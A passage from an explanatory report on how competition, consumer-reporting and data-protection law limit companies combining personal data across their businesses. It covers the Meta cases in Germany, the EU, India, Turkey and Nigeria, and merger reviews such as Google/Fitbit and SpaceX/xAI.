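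The gains from better matched advertising are easier to measure, but they go first to advertisers. In Meta's experiment, advertisers paid about a third more for each extra customer without data from other companies' sites. Some of that saving may reach customers as lower prices or free services. In credit, people whom banks would otherwise refuse gain, but someone whom the model wrongly scores too low may have been better off without it. Total gains can exceed total losses even though the people who lose have no way to find out why.

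### Why harm is hard to prove

The lawsuits over GM's data came after a Chevrolet driver near Seattle found records of his trips in a file held by the data broker LexisNexis. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2024 that his car insurance had risen by 21 per cent. An insurance agent told him that a LexisNexis report was one of the reasons. He asked LexisNexis for his file, and it sent him 258 pages, including details of 640 trips in his car.

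He could get the file because of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law on reports that companies use to make decisions about credit, insurance and jobs. Firms that produce such reports must show people their files, and an insurer that charges a customer more because of a report must tell them. But the law largely exempts what a company has learned from its own dealings with a customer, even when it passes this on to another business under the same ownership. If Ingrid lived in the US and a watch company passed her pulse readings to an insurer with the same owner, she might have no report to request. In the Allstate case, the customers rely on the allegation that Arity also supplied outside insurers and so counts as a reporting firm.

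This difference makes cases in which data crosses from one company to another easier to discover, so their number is a poor guide to how often owners use inferences internally. The scarcity of cases about a single owner shows neither that such uses are harmless nor that they are common.

Someone who suspects that an inference harmed them still has to show that it changed the outcome. Suppose premiums for similar drivers rise by an average of 8 per cent a year, with a typical variation of 10 percentage points, and an inference adds another 5 points. A driver whose premium rises by 13 per cent could not tell whether the inference was the cause, because about 31 per cent of drivers would see a rise at least that large without it. Comparing 1,000 drivers whose data the insurer used with 1,000 similar drivers whose data it did not would reveal the 5 points, since the sampling error would be only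 about 0.45 points. But only the insurer, or a regulator or court that can demand its records, could make that comparison.

Allstate raised this problem in its defence. It argued that the customers had not shown that anyone used their own data to set a price, or stated what they paid before and after. Judge Daniel held that they did not need those details to begin the case. They would have to prove their claims at trial, but by then they should have had a chance to obtain the companies' records.

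Some US claims fail even if the customer can prove an overcharge. The *filed rate doctrine* bars customers from suing an insurer for charging a rate that a regulator has approved, because courts treat that rate as reasonable. Daniel applied this rule to many of the state-law claims against Allstate, but allowed them to continue where the law offers *statutory damages*, amounts that a law sets without requiring proof of financial loss. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, sets 100 to 1,000 dollars per person for a wilful breach. Holland reports that the customers' lawyers say the case could cover as many as 45 million people. If a court accepted that number and found a wilful breach for each person, Arity would owe at least 4.5 billion dollars, whether or not anyone's premium had risen.

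## When has competition law stopped a company combining data?

Since 2019, authorities in Germany, Turkey, India and Nigeria have used competition law against Meta (formerly Facebook) for combining data from its services, but none has stopped the practice altogether. The German case ended with a right for users to refuse the combination, and in India an appeal tribunal replaced a five-year ban with a similar right. Customers who sue over an inference usually have to show that it changed what happened to them, and few can. If a competition authority proves that a company is dominant and that its terms are an abuse, it does not have to show that a profile raised anyone's premium.

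### The German order

Before 2019, people in Germany could use Facebook only if they let the company collect data about them elsewhere and attach it to their accounts. This data came from Facebook's other services, such as Instagram and WhatsApp, and from other companies' websites and apps that contained its software. The Bundeskartellamt (2019), Germany's competition authority, pointed out that a page with a "Like" button sent data to Facebook as soon as it loaded, even if the visitor never clicked the button. Other sites sent data without showing any Facebook symbol.

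On 6 February 2019 the authority prohibited these terms for private users living in Germany. Instagram and WhatsApp could go on collecting data, but Facebook needed a person's consent to attach that data, or data from other companies' sites, to their Facebook account, and it could not shut out anyone who refused. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, called this "an internal divestiture of Facebook's data". An ordinary divestiture requires a company to sell a business, whereas Facebook kept its businesses but had to keep their records apart unless the user agreed to combine them. The order did not cover data from Facebook's own site, because people who join a social network know that it will use such data to some extent.

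The authority first had to show that Facebook was dominant. It counted 23 million daily users in Germany, more than 95 per cent of the market for social networks. It excluded YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter and LinkedIn from that market because it thought they offered only parts of what a social network does. Facebook replied that "popularity is not dominance" and cited the authority's own survey, in which over 40 per cent of German social media users did not use Facebook. The survey shows that many people can do without Facebook, but it is weaker evidence about people whose friends and relatives are all on it, since they cannot move to another network alone.

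In *Facebook, Exploitative business terms pursuant to Section 19(1) GWB* (2019), the Bundeskartellamt treated Facebook's terms as an abuse of its dominant position. German courts had already held that a dominant company can abuse its position through unfair terms as well as excessive prices. To judge whether Facebook's terms were unfair, the authority compared them with the GDPR. Facebook's main legal ground for using the data was users' agreement to its terms, but the authority held that this agreement was not voluntary because the only alternative was to give up Facebook. It added that the terms hurt competitors, which could not build up comparable data.

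### The 2020 ruling and the missing choice

Facebook appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, which suspended the order in August 2019. The judges doubted that the order addressed any harm to competition. They reasoned that people who gave their data to Facebook could still give the same data to its rivals, and that a dominant company that breaks the GDPR does not automatically break competition law.

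Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed the suspension on 23 June 2020, finding no serious doubt that Facebook was dominant or that it had abused its position. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court treated compliance with the GDPR as irrelevant and asked instead whether users had any choice about how far Facebook personalised the service. People who wanted personalisation based on their activity on Facebook also had to accept personalisation based on their activity elsewhere, and supply the extra data for it. German lawyers call this an imposed extension of services.

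The court reasoned that a competitive market would probably have offered the choice, since many users wanted to disclose less. Suppose, as an invented example, that a social network has 100 users and earns 5 euros a month in advertising from each. If it combines their data with data from its other services, it earns 2 euros more per person. Thirty users dislike this enough to leave for a comparable rival if one exists, but only three leave if there is none.

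| Policy | Monthly income with a comparable rival | Monthly income without one |
|---|---|---|
| Join nobody's data | €500 | €500 |
| Join everyone's data | €490 | €679 |
| Let each user choose | €640 | €640 |

With a rival, the network earns most by letting people choose. Without one, it earns most by forcing everyone to accept.

The argument depends on users knowing what the network does. If none of the 100 knew, nobody would leave, and joining everyone's data would earn 700 euros with or without a rival. The Bundeskartellamt itself had said that many users were unaware of how much data Facebook collected elsewhere, so a company without market power might have been able to impose the same terms. The Federal Court of Justice did not require proof that only a dominant company could have imposed them. It ruled that it was enough for the terms to exploit users and be capable of hampering rivals,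 because the extra data made Facebook more attractive to advertisers and harder to challenge.

### May a competition authority apply privacy law?

Data-protection authorities enforce the GDPR. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main European base takes the lead. Meta's lead authority is the Irish Data Protection Commission. Bitkom, a German technology industry association, objected in 2019 that decisions under the GDPR belong to these authorities, which coordinate across the EU. Facebook complained that the order set "different rules that apply to only one company". Meta also argued in court that the competition authority had exceeded its powers (Euronews, 2023). If two agencies interpret the same law differently, a company could comply with one agency's interpretation and still breach the other's.

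In March 2021 the Düsseldorf court put the issue to the EU's Court of Justice, which interprets EU law and leaves national courts to apply it to the facts. The Court of Justice answered on 4 July 2023 in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023), case C-252/21. It held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse. The authority does not take over the work of a data-protection authority, because its order still rests on competition law. The court added that access to personal data had become a significant part of competition between digital companies, and that leaving privacy rules out of the assessment would ignore this.

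The court required competition authorities to cooperate with data-protection authorities so that their decisions would not conflict. A competition authority must first check whether a data-protection authority or the Court of Justice has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, the competition authority cannot depart from that ruling on the GDPR, though it may draw its own conclusions under competition law. If an investigation is under way, or nobody has looked at the conduct, it must consult the data-protection authorities. They must answer within a reasonable time, and if they do not, the competition authority may go ahead.

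The Bundeskartellamt appeared to have met this duty. In October and November 2018 it had contacted the German federal commissioner, the Hamburg authority and the Irish commission. All three confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts and did not object, so the Bundeskartellamt was doing work that none of them had begun. The arrangement also has a drawback for users, because if a lead authority wrongly approves a company's data practices, competition authorities elsewhere in the EU cannot contradict it on the GDPR.

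Facebook's complaint that the rules apply to only one company is weaker, because the law on abuse of dominance applies only to dominant companies, whose customers have fewer alternatives.

### Which legal grounds the EU court rejected

The Düsseldorf court had also asked whether Meta could justify combining data without consent. The GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data, and the Court of Justice considered all of them.

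| Legal ground | Meta's possible purpose | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Personalised content; smooth use across Meta's services | Neither appears necessary to provide Facebook |
| Legitimate interest | Personalised advertising | Users' interests prevail unless they consent |
| Legitimate interest | Network security | A valid interest, if Meta really needs data from elsewhere |
| Legitimate interest | Improving products | Possible in principle, but doubtful here |
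| Legitimate interest | Sharing information with the police | Unrelated to Meta's commercial activity |
| Legal obligation | Answering official requests | Valid only if a law actually requires this use of the data |
| Vital interests or public task | Safety and research | In principle, no |
| Consent | Any of these | Valid only if Meta proves that users gave it freely |

A company can rely on a contract to justify processing personal data only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to what it has promised the user. Mentioning the processing in the terms or showing that it is useful is not enough. Facebook could offer an equivalent service without personalised content. It also did not need data from Instagram to operate, since people could use each service under a separate agreement.

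The court held that Meta could not justify personalised advertising as a legitimate interest, because users cannot reasonably expect a social network, even a free one, to use their data this way without consent. It also noted that Meta tracked a large part of users' online activity, which could make them feel constantly watched. This reasoning resembles Nissenbaum's theory of context, which also gives weight to what people expected when a company collected their data.

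The security ruling would allow the company to use the location of Ingrid's watch to check her shop account for fraud, as long as it needed the location and had no less intrusive way to check equally well. The ruling would not cover her insurance quote.

The court held that users can validly consent to data processing by a dominant company. But dominance can make it harder to refuse, so it counts against the company, which has to prove that consent was free. Users must be able to refuse processing that the service does not need and still use the service. They should also be able to consent separately to the processing of data from Facebook and data from elsewhere. The court added that a company could offer those who refuse an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta later cited this phrase to support making users choose between paying and accepting personalised ads,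 a model that regulators went on to dispute.

### Sensitive facts about users and others

The Düsseldorf court had also asked whether Meta processes special-category data when people visit dating, health or political sites that report visits to Facebook. The Court of Justice held that it does whenever the records Meta collects and links can reveal such information.

The prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, whether or not the company was looking for it, and whether it concerns the user or someone else. If the court's reasoning extends to Ingrid's case, the company cannot defend its 81 per cent by showing that she has no heart condition, or by saying that the model was only meant to predict insurance costs. The messages to the clinic could also be health data about her father, who may have no account with the company.

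If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. The prohibition could therefore cover a large part of any joined profile. Visiting a site does not by itself make a person's interests public. Clicking a "Like" button does so only if the person had knowingly chosen to show that information to everyone.

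The court left the Düsseldorf judges to determine whether Meta's data actually revealed such facts, but they never did because Meta withdrew its appeal. The court's interpretation of the GDPR still guides courts throughout the EU.

### What users got in 2024

The Bundeskartellamt closed the case on 10 October 2024, five years and eight months after its order. The order became final when Meta withdrew its appeal. By then the two sides had negotiated changes, which the Bundeskartellamt lists in *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024).

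The most important measure was Accounts Center, Meta's shared settings page. It lets people keep Facebook and Instagram separate and still use both without a significant loss of quality. If they do, Meta may not share data between the two for advertising. The cookie settings let users stop Meta from combining their Facebook or Instagram data with data from other companies' sites and apps. People who refuse can still use their Facebook login on other sites. Previously, they could do this only if they accepted the combining of all such data. Meta also agreed to show prominent notices, with links to the new options, to people who had already accepted combining.

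Meta may still combine the data of users who consent and use it for advertising. It may also use people's activity on Facebook to profile them there, because the order never covered that. Regardless of a person's settings, Meta combines usage data for security, but only temporarily and for a period fixed in advance.

In *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook*, an overview of its cases, the Bundeskartellamt judged that Meta's Accounts Center let people make a "largely free and informed" choice, though some details could be improved. It warned that other laws might set a stricter standard. In its closing statement, it said that some competition concerns may remain and that other authorities now have better tools to address them, including the EU's Digital Markets Act. The statement doesn't give the number of people who keep their accounts separate, so it is hard to tell how much combining the case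 prevented.

### WhatsApp in India

In 2021 WhatsApp told its users in India to accept wider sharing of their data with Meta or lose access to the app. In November 2024 the Competition Commission of India (CCI) fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees (about 25 million dollars) and banned WhatsApp from sharing user data with other Meta companies for advertising for five years. The ban went further than the German order because it applied even to users who were willing to share.

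The National Company Law Appellate Tribunal lifted the ban on 4 November 2025 but kept the fine. It agreed that WhatsApp had imposed unfair conditions and that sharing data strengthened Meta in online display advertising. The tribunal also found that rivals without similar data faced barriers to entry, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *WhatsApp Must Seek Clear User Consent for All Data Uses*. It set aside, for lack of evidence, a separate charge that Meta had used its dominance in messaging to protect its position in advertising.

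The tribunal's first order left unclear how far users' rights extended. On 15 December 2025 the tribunal clarified that these rights cover every non-essential use of WhatsApp data, including advertising. Meta had argued that it shared data for advertising only when people used optional features. The tribunal said Meta still had to inform users and get their consent. Meta must list the categories of data it shares, explain what each is for, and let people change their minds at any time.

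Reports of the ruling describe both consent and a right to opt out, which can have very different results. Suppose that out of 100 users, 20 want their data shared, 30 object and 50 never open the settings. If sharing requires active consent, at most 20 users' data is shared, compared with 70 if sharing continues until a user opts out.

India's Supreme Court raised the same problem in early February 2026, when it heard appeals from both sides. The judges doubted that people in rural areas could understand the privacy terms, and Justice Joymalya Bagchi called WhatsApp users' agreement "manufactured consent", according to Open Magazine's *Supreme Court Takes On WhatsApp–Meta Over Data Sharing, Flags ‘Forced Consent’*. Chief Justice Surya Kant said the court would not allow the companies to share "a single piece of information". These were remarks at a hearing and did not restore the ban.

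On 23 February 2026 WhatsApp and Meta dropped their request to suspend the tribunal's order and promised to comply by 16 March. The Hitavada's *Will comply with CCI directions on data sharing, WhatsApp tells SC* (2026) reports that the court left the main appeals open. They still appear to be pending, so the court could restore the ban or overturn the finding against WhatsApp.

### Turkey, Nigeria and Google's German commitments

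Turkey's competition authority fined Meta 346.7 million lira (about 19 million dollars) in October 2022 for combining data from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The authority found that the practice made it harder for competitors to enter or grow in social networking and online display advertising. In 2024 it ordered Meta not to merge data from its new network, Threads, with Instagram data unless users consented. Meta shut Threads in Turkey that April instead of offering users that choice.

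Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta 220 million dollars in July 2024, after a joint investigation with the national data-protection authority into WhatsApp's privacy policy. The commission found that Meta had denied Nigerians control over their data, shared the data without authorisation, and treated them worse than users in comparable countries. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. By investigating together, the two agencies avoided much of the argument that arose in Germany over which agency should act.

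Google accepted limits on combining data in Germany without a finding of abuse. Section 19a of the German competition act, added in 2021, allows the Bundeskartellamt to prohibit certain conduct by companies that have special importance across many markets. In October 2023 Google committed to giving users a choice before it combines their data across services. The commitments apply to more than 25 services not already covered by the EU's Digital Markets Act, including Gmail, Google News and Contacts.

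Section 19a also helped end Meta's requirement that buyers link its virtual-reality headsets to a Facebook account. Meta dropped the requirement after the Bundeskartellamt opened a case.

### Claims by users

In the UK, the competition law scholar Liza Lovdahl Gormsen is suing Meta on behalf of millions of Facebook users. She alleges that Meta abused its dominance by requiring people to give it data from outside Facebook in order to use Facebook. Part of the claim seeks *user damages*, the fee that people could reasonably have charged for letting someone use what belongs to them. In July 2026 Meta lost an appeal to exclude this part (Law360, *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim*).

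User damages could ease the problem that Allstate's customers faced, because users would not have to show that Meta's profiles cost them money elsewhere. If 40 million people could each have charged 10 pounds for their data, for example, the total would be 400 million pounds. But Meta's defeat only allows users to seek this payment, and they still have to prove the abuse and persuade the tribunal that their data had a price.

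In the US, users allege that Facebook monopolised "personal social network services" and so obtained their data without paying for it. They asked an appeals court to revive the claims in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026). This route is harder in the US than in Europe, because US law generally lets a company that gained its monopoly lawfully charge what it likes. Users therefore have to challenge how Facebook won or kept its position, not just the terms it imposed afterwards.

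### Exploitation, exclusion and quality

In an exploitation case, the authority needs a standard for deciding when a dominant company takes too much from its users. The Bundeskartellamt used the GDPR, and the Federal Court of Justice used the choice that users would have had under competition. PYMNTS's *Personal Data Exploitation as Excessive Pricing* (2024) considers another option, treating personal data as a price and asking whether it is excessive. European courts usually test a price by comparing it with the cost of the product or with what competitors charge. Neither comparison is easy with data, because there is no agreed way to value one person's browsing history, and Ingrid can give the same pulse readings to two companies but can't give both the same 10-euro note.

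Theories of exclusion, which concern harm to competitors, mattered more in Turkey and in part of the Indian case. Under these theories, the authority has to show that combining the data gives the owner an advantage rivals cannot match. The losses Wernerfelt and colleagues measured among Meta's advertisers are some evidence of such an advantage. But in the Alipay study the gains from adding more users levelled off, so a rival might need far less data than Meta has to match it.

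Exploitation and exclusion can call for opposite remedies. A person whose data a company exploits wants less sharing, while a competitor shut out of a market might ask for access to the same data. A right to refuse combining is a better remedy for exploitation than for exclusion. If 20 per cent of users refuse, they get what they wanted, but the owner still has combined profiles of the other 80 per cent and a new rival has none. India's five-year ban would have done more for rivals, but users who preferred personalised ads would have lost out.

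Treating *privacy as quality* connects harm to users with a loss of competition. A company that charges nothing cannot easily raise its price from zero, but it can make its service worse by demanding more data. An authority could treat weaker privacy protection much like a price rise and ask whether competition would have prevented it. The German court's reasoning about choice was similar, although that court did not measure quality.

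Measuring quality is hard because people disagree about what counts as better. In the social network with 100 users, 30 saw joined data as a reason to leave, while others may have liked the more relevant posts it allowed. An authority could ask people how much they would pay to keep their data separate, but most would be guessing, since they do not know what the company could infer. It could also look at what people do when offered a choice, as long as the screen does not steer them towards one answer. The Bundeskartellamt discussed the design of Accounts Center with Meta for this reason, and Meta changed the page before the authority found that the choice was largely free.

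## Can merger review keep datasets apart?

The German and Indian authorities acted after Meta had started combining data. Merger review lets an authority act earlier, because companies usually have to report a large takeover and wait for approval before completing it. The authority can block the deal, or approve it on condition that the buyer keeps the two companies' data apart.

In merger review, the European Commission asks whether a takeover would significantly impede competition, and US law prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen it. Authorities often begin by measuring concentration as the sum of the squares of all the shares in a market. If a company with 20 per cent of fitness-watch sales bought one with 8 per cent, the total would rise by 28² − 20² − 8² = 320 points. If an online shop bought the smaller watchmaker instead, the total would not change in either market,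 even though the shop could now add pulse readings to its customers' purchase records.

An authority can still object if the data would make it too hard for rivals to compete, though privacy is not itself the test. Objections of any kind are rare. The Commission has approved over 99 per cent of past mergers, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

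### Facebook, WhatsApp and a false answer

Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for 19 billion dollars in February 2014. WhatsApp had hundreds of millions of users but had earned only about 10 million dollars the year before. EU notification thresholds are based on turnover, not data, so the deal fell below them. The Commission reviewed it only because Facebook asked for a single review instead of several national ones.

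The Commission approved the deal in October 2014 without conditions. It reasoned that many people already used both apps, that rival messaging apps were easy to find, and that plenty of data useful for advertising would remain outside Facebook's control. It held that privacy concerns about the larger pool of data were a matter for data-protection law.

Facebook had told the Commission twice that it could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. But WhatsApp identified people by phone number, and many people had given Facebook the same number. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would link users' phone numbers to Facebook accounts. The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook 110 million euros, about 0.6 per cent of the price it had agreed to pay for WhatsApp.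 Facebook said the errors were not intentional.

The Commission can revoke an approval that rests on incorrect information. It left this one in place because it had also found that the merger would not harm competition even if Facebook did match the accounts. So a truthful answer would probably not have kept the data apart either. Keeping them apart was left to the later WhatsApp cases in Germany, India and elsewhere.

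### Google, Fitbit and the data silo

Google announced in November 2019 that it would buy Fitbit. The two companies barely competed, and Fitbit had a small share of the European smartwatch market. But according to *Mergers* (2020), the European Commission's press release on its decision, Fitbit's health data would have made Google's ads harder for rivals to match, and advertisers would have paid more. The campaign group Privacy International took part in the review as an interested third party (European Commission, *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, 2020). Others objected that users would lose track of what happened to their health data, and the Commission replied that merger control did not cover such concerns.

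The European Commission approved the purchase on 17 December 2020, subject to commitments set out in full in *Case M.9660* (2020). They cover two kinds of data about people in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and the UK. *Measured Body Data* describe someone's body, fitness, nutrition or wellness, and come from the devices' sensors or from what people type into the apps. *Health and Fitness Activity Location Data* show where someone was during a tracked activity, such as a run. The commitments do not cover location data that Google Maps collects on the same run.

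Google must keep both kinds in a restricted store, separate from any dataset that its advertising services can use. The same rule covers data derived from them, if they concern an identifiable person. If Google calculated Ingrid's probability of heart disease from her Fitbit pulse readings, it would have to keep that probability in the store with the readings. The limits on uses other than advertising are looser.

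| What Google might do with a European user's Fitbit data | Under the commitments |
|---|---|
| Choose or measure ads, on its own sites or other companies' | Banned |
| Use them in Search, Maps, Assistant or YouTube | Allowed if the user agrees |
| Use them in its health and fitness services | Allowed without that choice |
| Let approved staff use them for research and product development | Allowed, except for ads |
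| Check for fraud and security problems | Allowed |
| Train AI models | Not mentioned |

Other laws, including the GDPR, still apply to every row. But the advertising ban alone would not have stopped Ingrid's insurance quote. If Google had owned the shop that made the quote, the commitments would have let the shop use her pulse readings, provided she had once agreed to share them with other Google services.

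The same package restricts competing health apps more than it restricts Google. To protect those apps, Google promised to keep giving them free access to Fitbit data when users consent. The apps may not use the data for personalised advertising or to judge creditworthiness, or pass it to data brokers. Google accepted only the advertising ban for itself.

### Does the separation cover model training?

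The commitments ban using the data "in or for Google Ads", so training an advertising model directly on Europeans' pulse readings would break them. Approved staff may use the data for product development and research, which would allow them to train a model for a sleep-tracking feature. It is less clear whether Google could later reuse that model to select ads. The commitments protect derived data only if they relate to an identifiable person, and Google could argue that a model's internal numbers do not. The Commission could reply that reusing the model this way would still mean using the original data for advertising.

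Label transfer is a simpler way around the separation. The advertising ban protects people in the countries listed above, and visitors only after they have connected from there for more than 30 consecutive days. Google could in principle train a model on American Fitbit users to learn which searches go with a raised pulse, then apply it to the searches of someone in Hamburg, without using any European's Fitbit readings. In 2019 Google publicly promised not to use Fitbit health data for its ads, without limiting this to Europe, but the Commission's commitments do not make that wider promise enforceable.

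### Who checks, and until when

An independent trustee monitors the separation. The European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660* names it as the London branch of ING Bank, whose appointment the Commission approved on 13 January 2021. Google pays the trustee, which must be free of conflicts of interest and must appoint a technical expert. The trustee has access to Google's records, staff and premises, audits the separation twice a year, and reports to the Commission after every six months. It may pass its reports to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

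Much of the routine audit consists of comparing lists. For each employee with access, Google records their name, role and reason for access, along with confirmation that they are not in a reporting line connected with advertising. The trustee checks that everyone in the access logs appears in these records and that no stated reason relates to ads. This should expose an advertising engineer who opens the data store. A pattern that leaves the store inside a model would be harder to spot, because the person who trained the model may have had a valid reason for access.

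If Google broke the advertising ban or the separation, the approval would no longer apply, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover. The limit is 1 per cent for giving misleading information, the offence in the WhatsApp case.

Google's commitments end on 17 December 2030. During the last year, the Commission may extend the advertising ban and the data separation by up to ten years, but it cannot extend users' right to keep their data out of Search, Maps and Google's other services. The commitments do not require Google to delete the data when they end, so it could still hold ten years of readings.

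### UnitedHealth and rivals' data

The US Justice Department sued in February 2022 to stop UnitedHealth, which owns the country's largest health insurer, from buying Change Healthcare for about $13 billion. Change carried claims between doctors and insurers, including UnitedHealth's competitors. The department argued that UnitedHealth would study its rivals' claims data and copy their ideas, so the rivals would put less effort into new ones. The case concerned insurers' commercial secrets, not patients' privacy.

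Judge Carl Nichols rejected the argument in September 2022. He ordered the sale of ClaimsXten, a Change product that competed with one of United's, but allowed the rest of the deal. United already had *firewalls*, which are rules and technical barriers, to keep its insurance business away from other insurers' data. Its data-services business, Optum, also earned money from those insurers and would lose their business if it betrayed their trust. Witnesses from rival insurers did not say that they would innovate less. The government dropped its appeal in 2023.

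The argument from incentives depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose misusing the data would earn United 50 million dollars, and discovery would cost it 1 billion in lost business. Misuse would be unprofitable at a 10 per cent chance of discovery, when the expected loss is 100 million, but profitable at 2 per cent, when it is 20 million. Insurers have contracts, lawyers and specialists who might notice that a competitor keeps anticipating their plans. Ingrid has no comparable way to discover that a watch business has passed on her pulse data, so the risk of losing her as a customer restrains the business's owner much less.

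In February 2024 criminals broke into Change's systems and stole data about some 190 million people. This does not contradict Nichols, since an independent Change could have suffered the same attack, and the attack did not require anyone inside United to misuse data. A firewall between two departments was not meant to stop outside attacks.

European officials have been more willing to act when a merger would give a company access to its rivals' data. Access to commercially sensitive data was the main reason for the remedies in Universal Music Group's purchase of Downtown, a music-services company, according to The Global Legal Post's *European Union* (2026).

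### X, xAI and SpaceX

Merger review depends on a change of control, and one person can combine several businesses without changing who controls them. Elon Musk bought the social network Twitter, now X, in October 2022, after the US waiting period for merger review had expired and before his AI company, xAI, existed. In March 2025 xAI bought X for 33 billion dollars, according to Reuters' *EU says it is probing corporate structure of Musk's X* (2025). On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI. SpaceX also runs the satellite internet service Starlink, so one company now has people's posts on X, their conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok, and the addresses of homes with a Starlink dish.

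No authority appears to have reviewed either of the last two deals as a merger. US rules exempt acquisitions in which the same person controls buyer and target, usually by holding at least half the votes or the right to appoint half the board. In a law-firm commentary, *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line*, Patel (2026) suggests that SpaceX may have relied on this exemption and notes that neither company confirmed whether it had notified the deal. SpaceX's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes both deals as "between entities under common control", an accounting description that is consistent with the exemption. US agencies can still challenge an exempt deal afterwards if it harms competition.

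The US clearances of March 2026 covered purchases of SpaceX shares by investors such as Tesla and Valor Equity Partners, not the combination of SpaceX with xAI, according to Analytics Insight's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance*. In the EU, the Commission asked X for information about its new structure in June 2025, as it would for any other platform it had designated for closer supervision. EU merger law does not treat a reorganisation under one controller as a merger.

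Grok could already draw on posts from X before xAI bought the network, so even a full review in 2025 would have come too late to prevent that access.

### Privacy in the new EU guidelines

The Commission's old merger guidelines, from 2004 and 2008, dealt with data protection and privacy "briefly, or not at all", according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Evolving Role of Non-Price Competitive Parameters in EU Merger Review*. In practice the Commission had already gone further, saying in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Vestager warns tech giants on data use* that weaker data protection could count as harm to competition, and that it had considered data in Apple's purchase of the music-recognition app Shazam and Microsoft's of LinkedIn.

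Draft EU merger guidelines published in 2026 listed privacy among the things besides price that a merger can improve or worsen (Latham & Watkins' *New Draft EU Merger Guidelines*). They treated data as a source of market power, according to Mondaq's *A New Playbook for EU Merger Control*. They also allowed the Commission to object to a merger because of *entrenchment*, in which a dominant company buys something that makes its position harder to attack (Chambers' *Draft Merger Guidelines Out* (2026)). The Commission had much the same concern about Google's advertising business in the Fitbit case.

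The Commission adopted the final guidelines in December 2026, and they apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027. *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (EUbusiness, 2026) lists innovation, sustainability and resilience among the key elements. It doesn't list privacy or data, but that doesn't show that the Commission dropped them from the guidelines.

Counting privacy as a form of quality helps most when the merging companies compete over it. If two messaging apps win users from each other by promising to collect less data, a merger removes the pressure to keep those promises. A shop and a watchmaker don't compete over privacy, so their merger could worsen Ingrid's privacy without reducing competition over it. The CCP, a competition research centre at the University of East Anglia, told the UK competition authority that where combining datasets does not harm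 competition, merger control could address the loss of privacy only if the public-interest review were amended. EU law lets governments intervene in mergers to protect public security, media plurality and the soundness of financial firms. A government that wanted to intervene to protect privacy would need the Commission to recognise it as another ground for intervention.

### Do separation promises last?

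The Commission has announced no breach of the Fitbit commitments in nearly six years, which is some evidence that Google has complied, since the trustee has had many chances to report a problem. But the trustee's reports go to the Commission, with a non-confidential copy to Google, and the commitments do not require anyone to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the trustee has checked. Google has also told Fitbit users to move to Google accounts. The commitments require their data to go into the restricted store when they move, but Google no longer needs to work out which Fitbit user is which Google user, so only access rules now keep the records apart.

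A company can more easily drop a promise that no authority has made binding. Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick in 2008, after the US Federal Trade Commission had declined to impose privacy conditions. For most of the next decade, Google kept DoubleClick's records of people's browsing separate from their names by default. In 2016 it changed its policy, and ProPublica reported that Google was now combining the two by default for new accounts and had asked existing users to agree to it.

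Google offered Australia's competition authority a binding promise of a ten-year advertising ban and data separation, on nearly the same terms as in Europe. The authority rejected the offer in December 2020 because it was not satisfied that anyone could monitor and enforce such a long promise in a complex and fast-changing industry. Google completed the purchase the following month, while the Australian investigation was still open.

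## What does privacy law say about combined profiles?

The GDPR applies to businesses of any size for as long as they hold personal data, and it makes no general exception for data that stay within one owner's businesses. By contrast, Google's promises about Fitbit data expire, and the law on abuse of dominance applies only to companies with great market power.

### Sharing within a group

Under the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to use personal data is a *controller*. Companies in the same group are usually separate controllers, so a watch business needs a legal ground to pass pulse readings to its sister shop, just as it would to pass them to an unrelated company. According to the regulation's preamble, though, companies in a group may have a legitimate interest in exchanging data for internal administration. That could cover a shared billing department, but not an insurance seller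 pricing Ingrid's holiday insurance.

An owner could avoid the transfer by running all its services through one company, but *purpose limitation* would still apply. A company must state its purposes when it collects data, and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, it has to consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the person and any safeguards, such as encryption. Most of these factors weigh against Ingrid's quote. A fitness chart has little to do with an insurance premium, the readings concern her health, and she pays 55 euros more than most customers her age. The factors weigh less heavily against using her watch's location to stop fraud. If the company had collected the readings with her consent, it would generally have to ask her again before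 using them to price insurance.

### Limits of time and type

A second principle, *data minimisation*, allows a company to use only the data it needs for its purpose. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, relied on it in a dispute with Meta. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a social network may not use all the data it has about a person for targeted advertising without limiting how long it uses the data or distinguishing between types of data. This applies whether the data came from the person or from others, and whether it was collected on the platform or elsewhere. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the court described keeping users' data indefinitely for this purpose as a "disproportionate interference" with their rights.

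Minimisation applies in addition to the need for a legal ground, so it still protects a user who consents to personalised ads. But the court did not say how many months a company may keep data or which types it must leave out. A company that deleted browsing records after a year and excluded visits to medical sites would have limits on both time and type, and could go on combining everything else until a court or authority found those limits too loose. It could also draw inferences from the records before deleting them. If the shop deleted Ingrid's cuff purchase but kept the 81 per cent figure, the deletion would give her little protection unless the time limit also applied to that figure.

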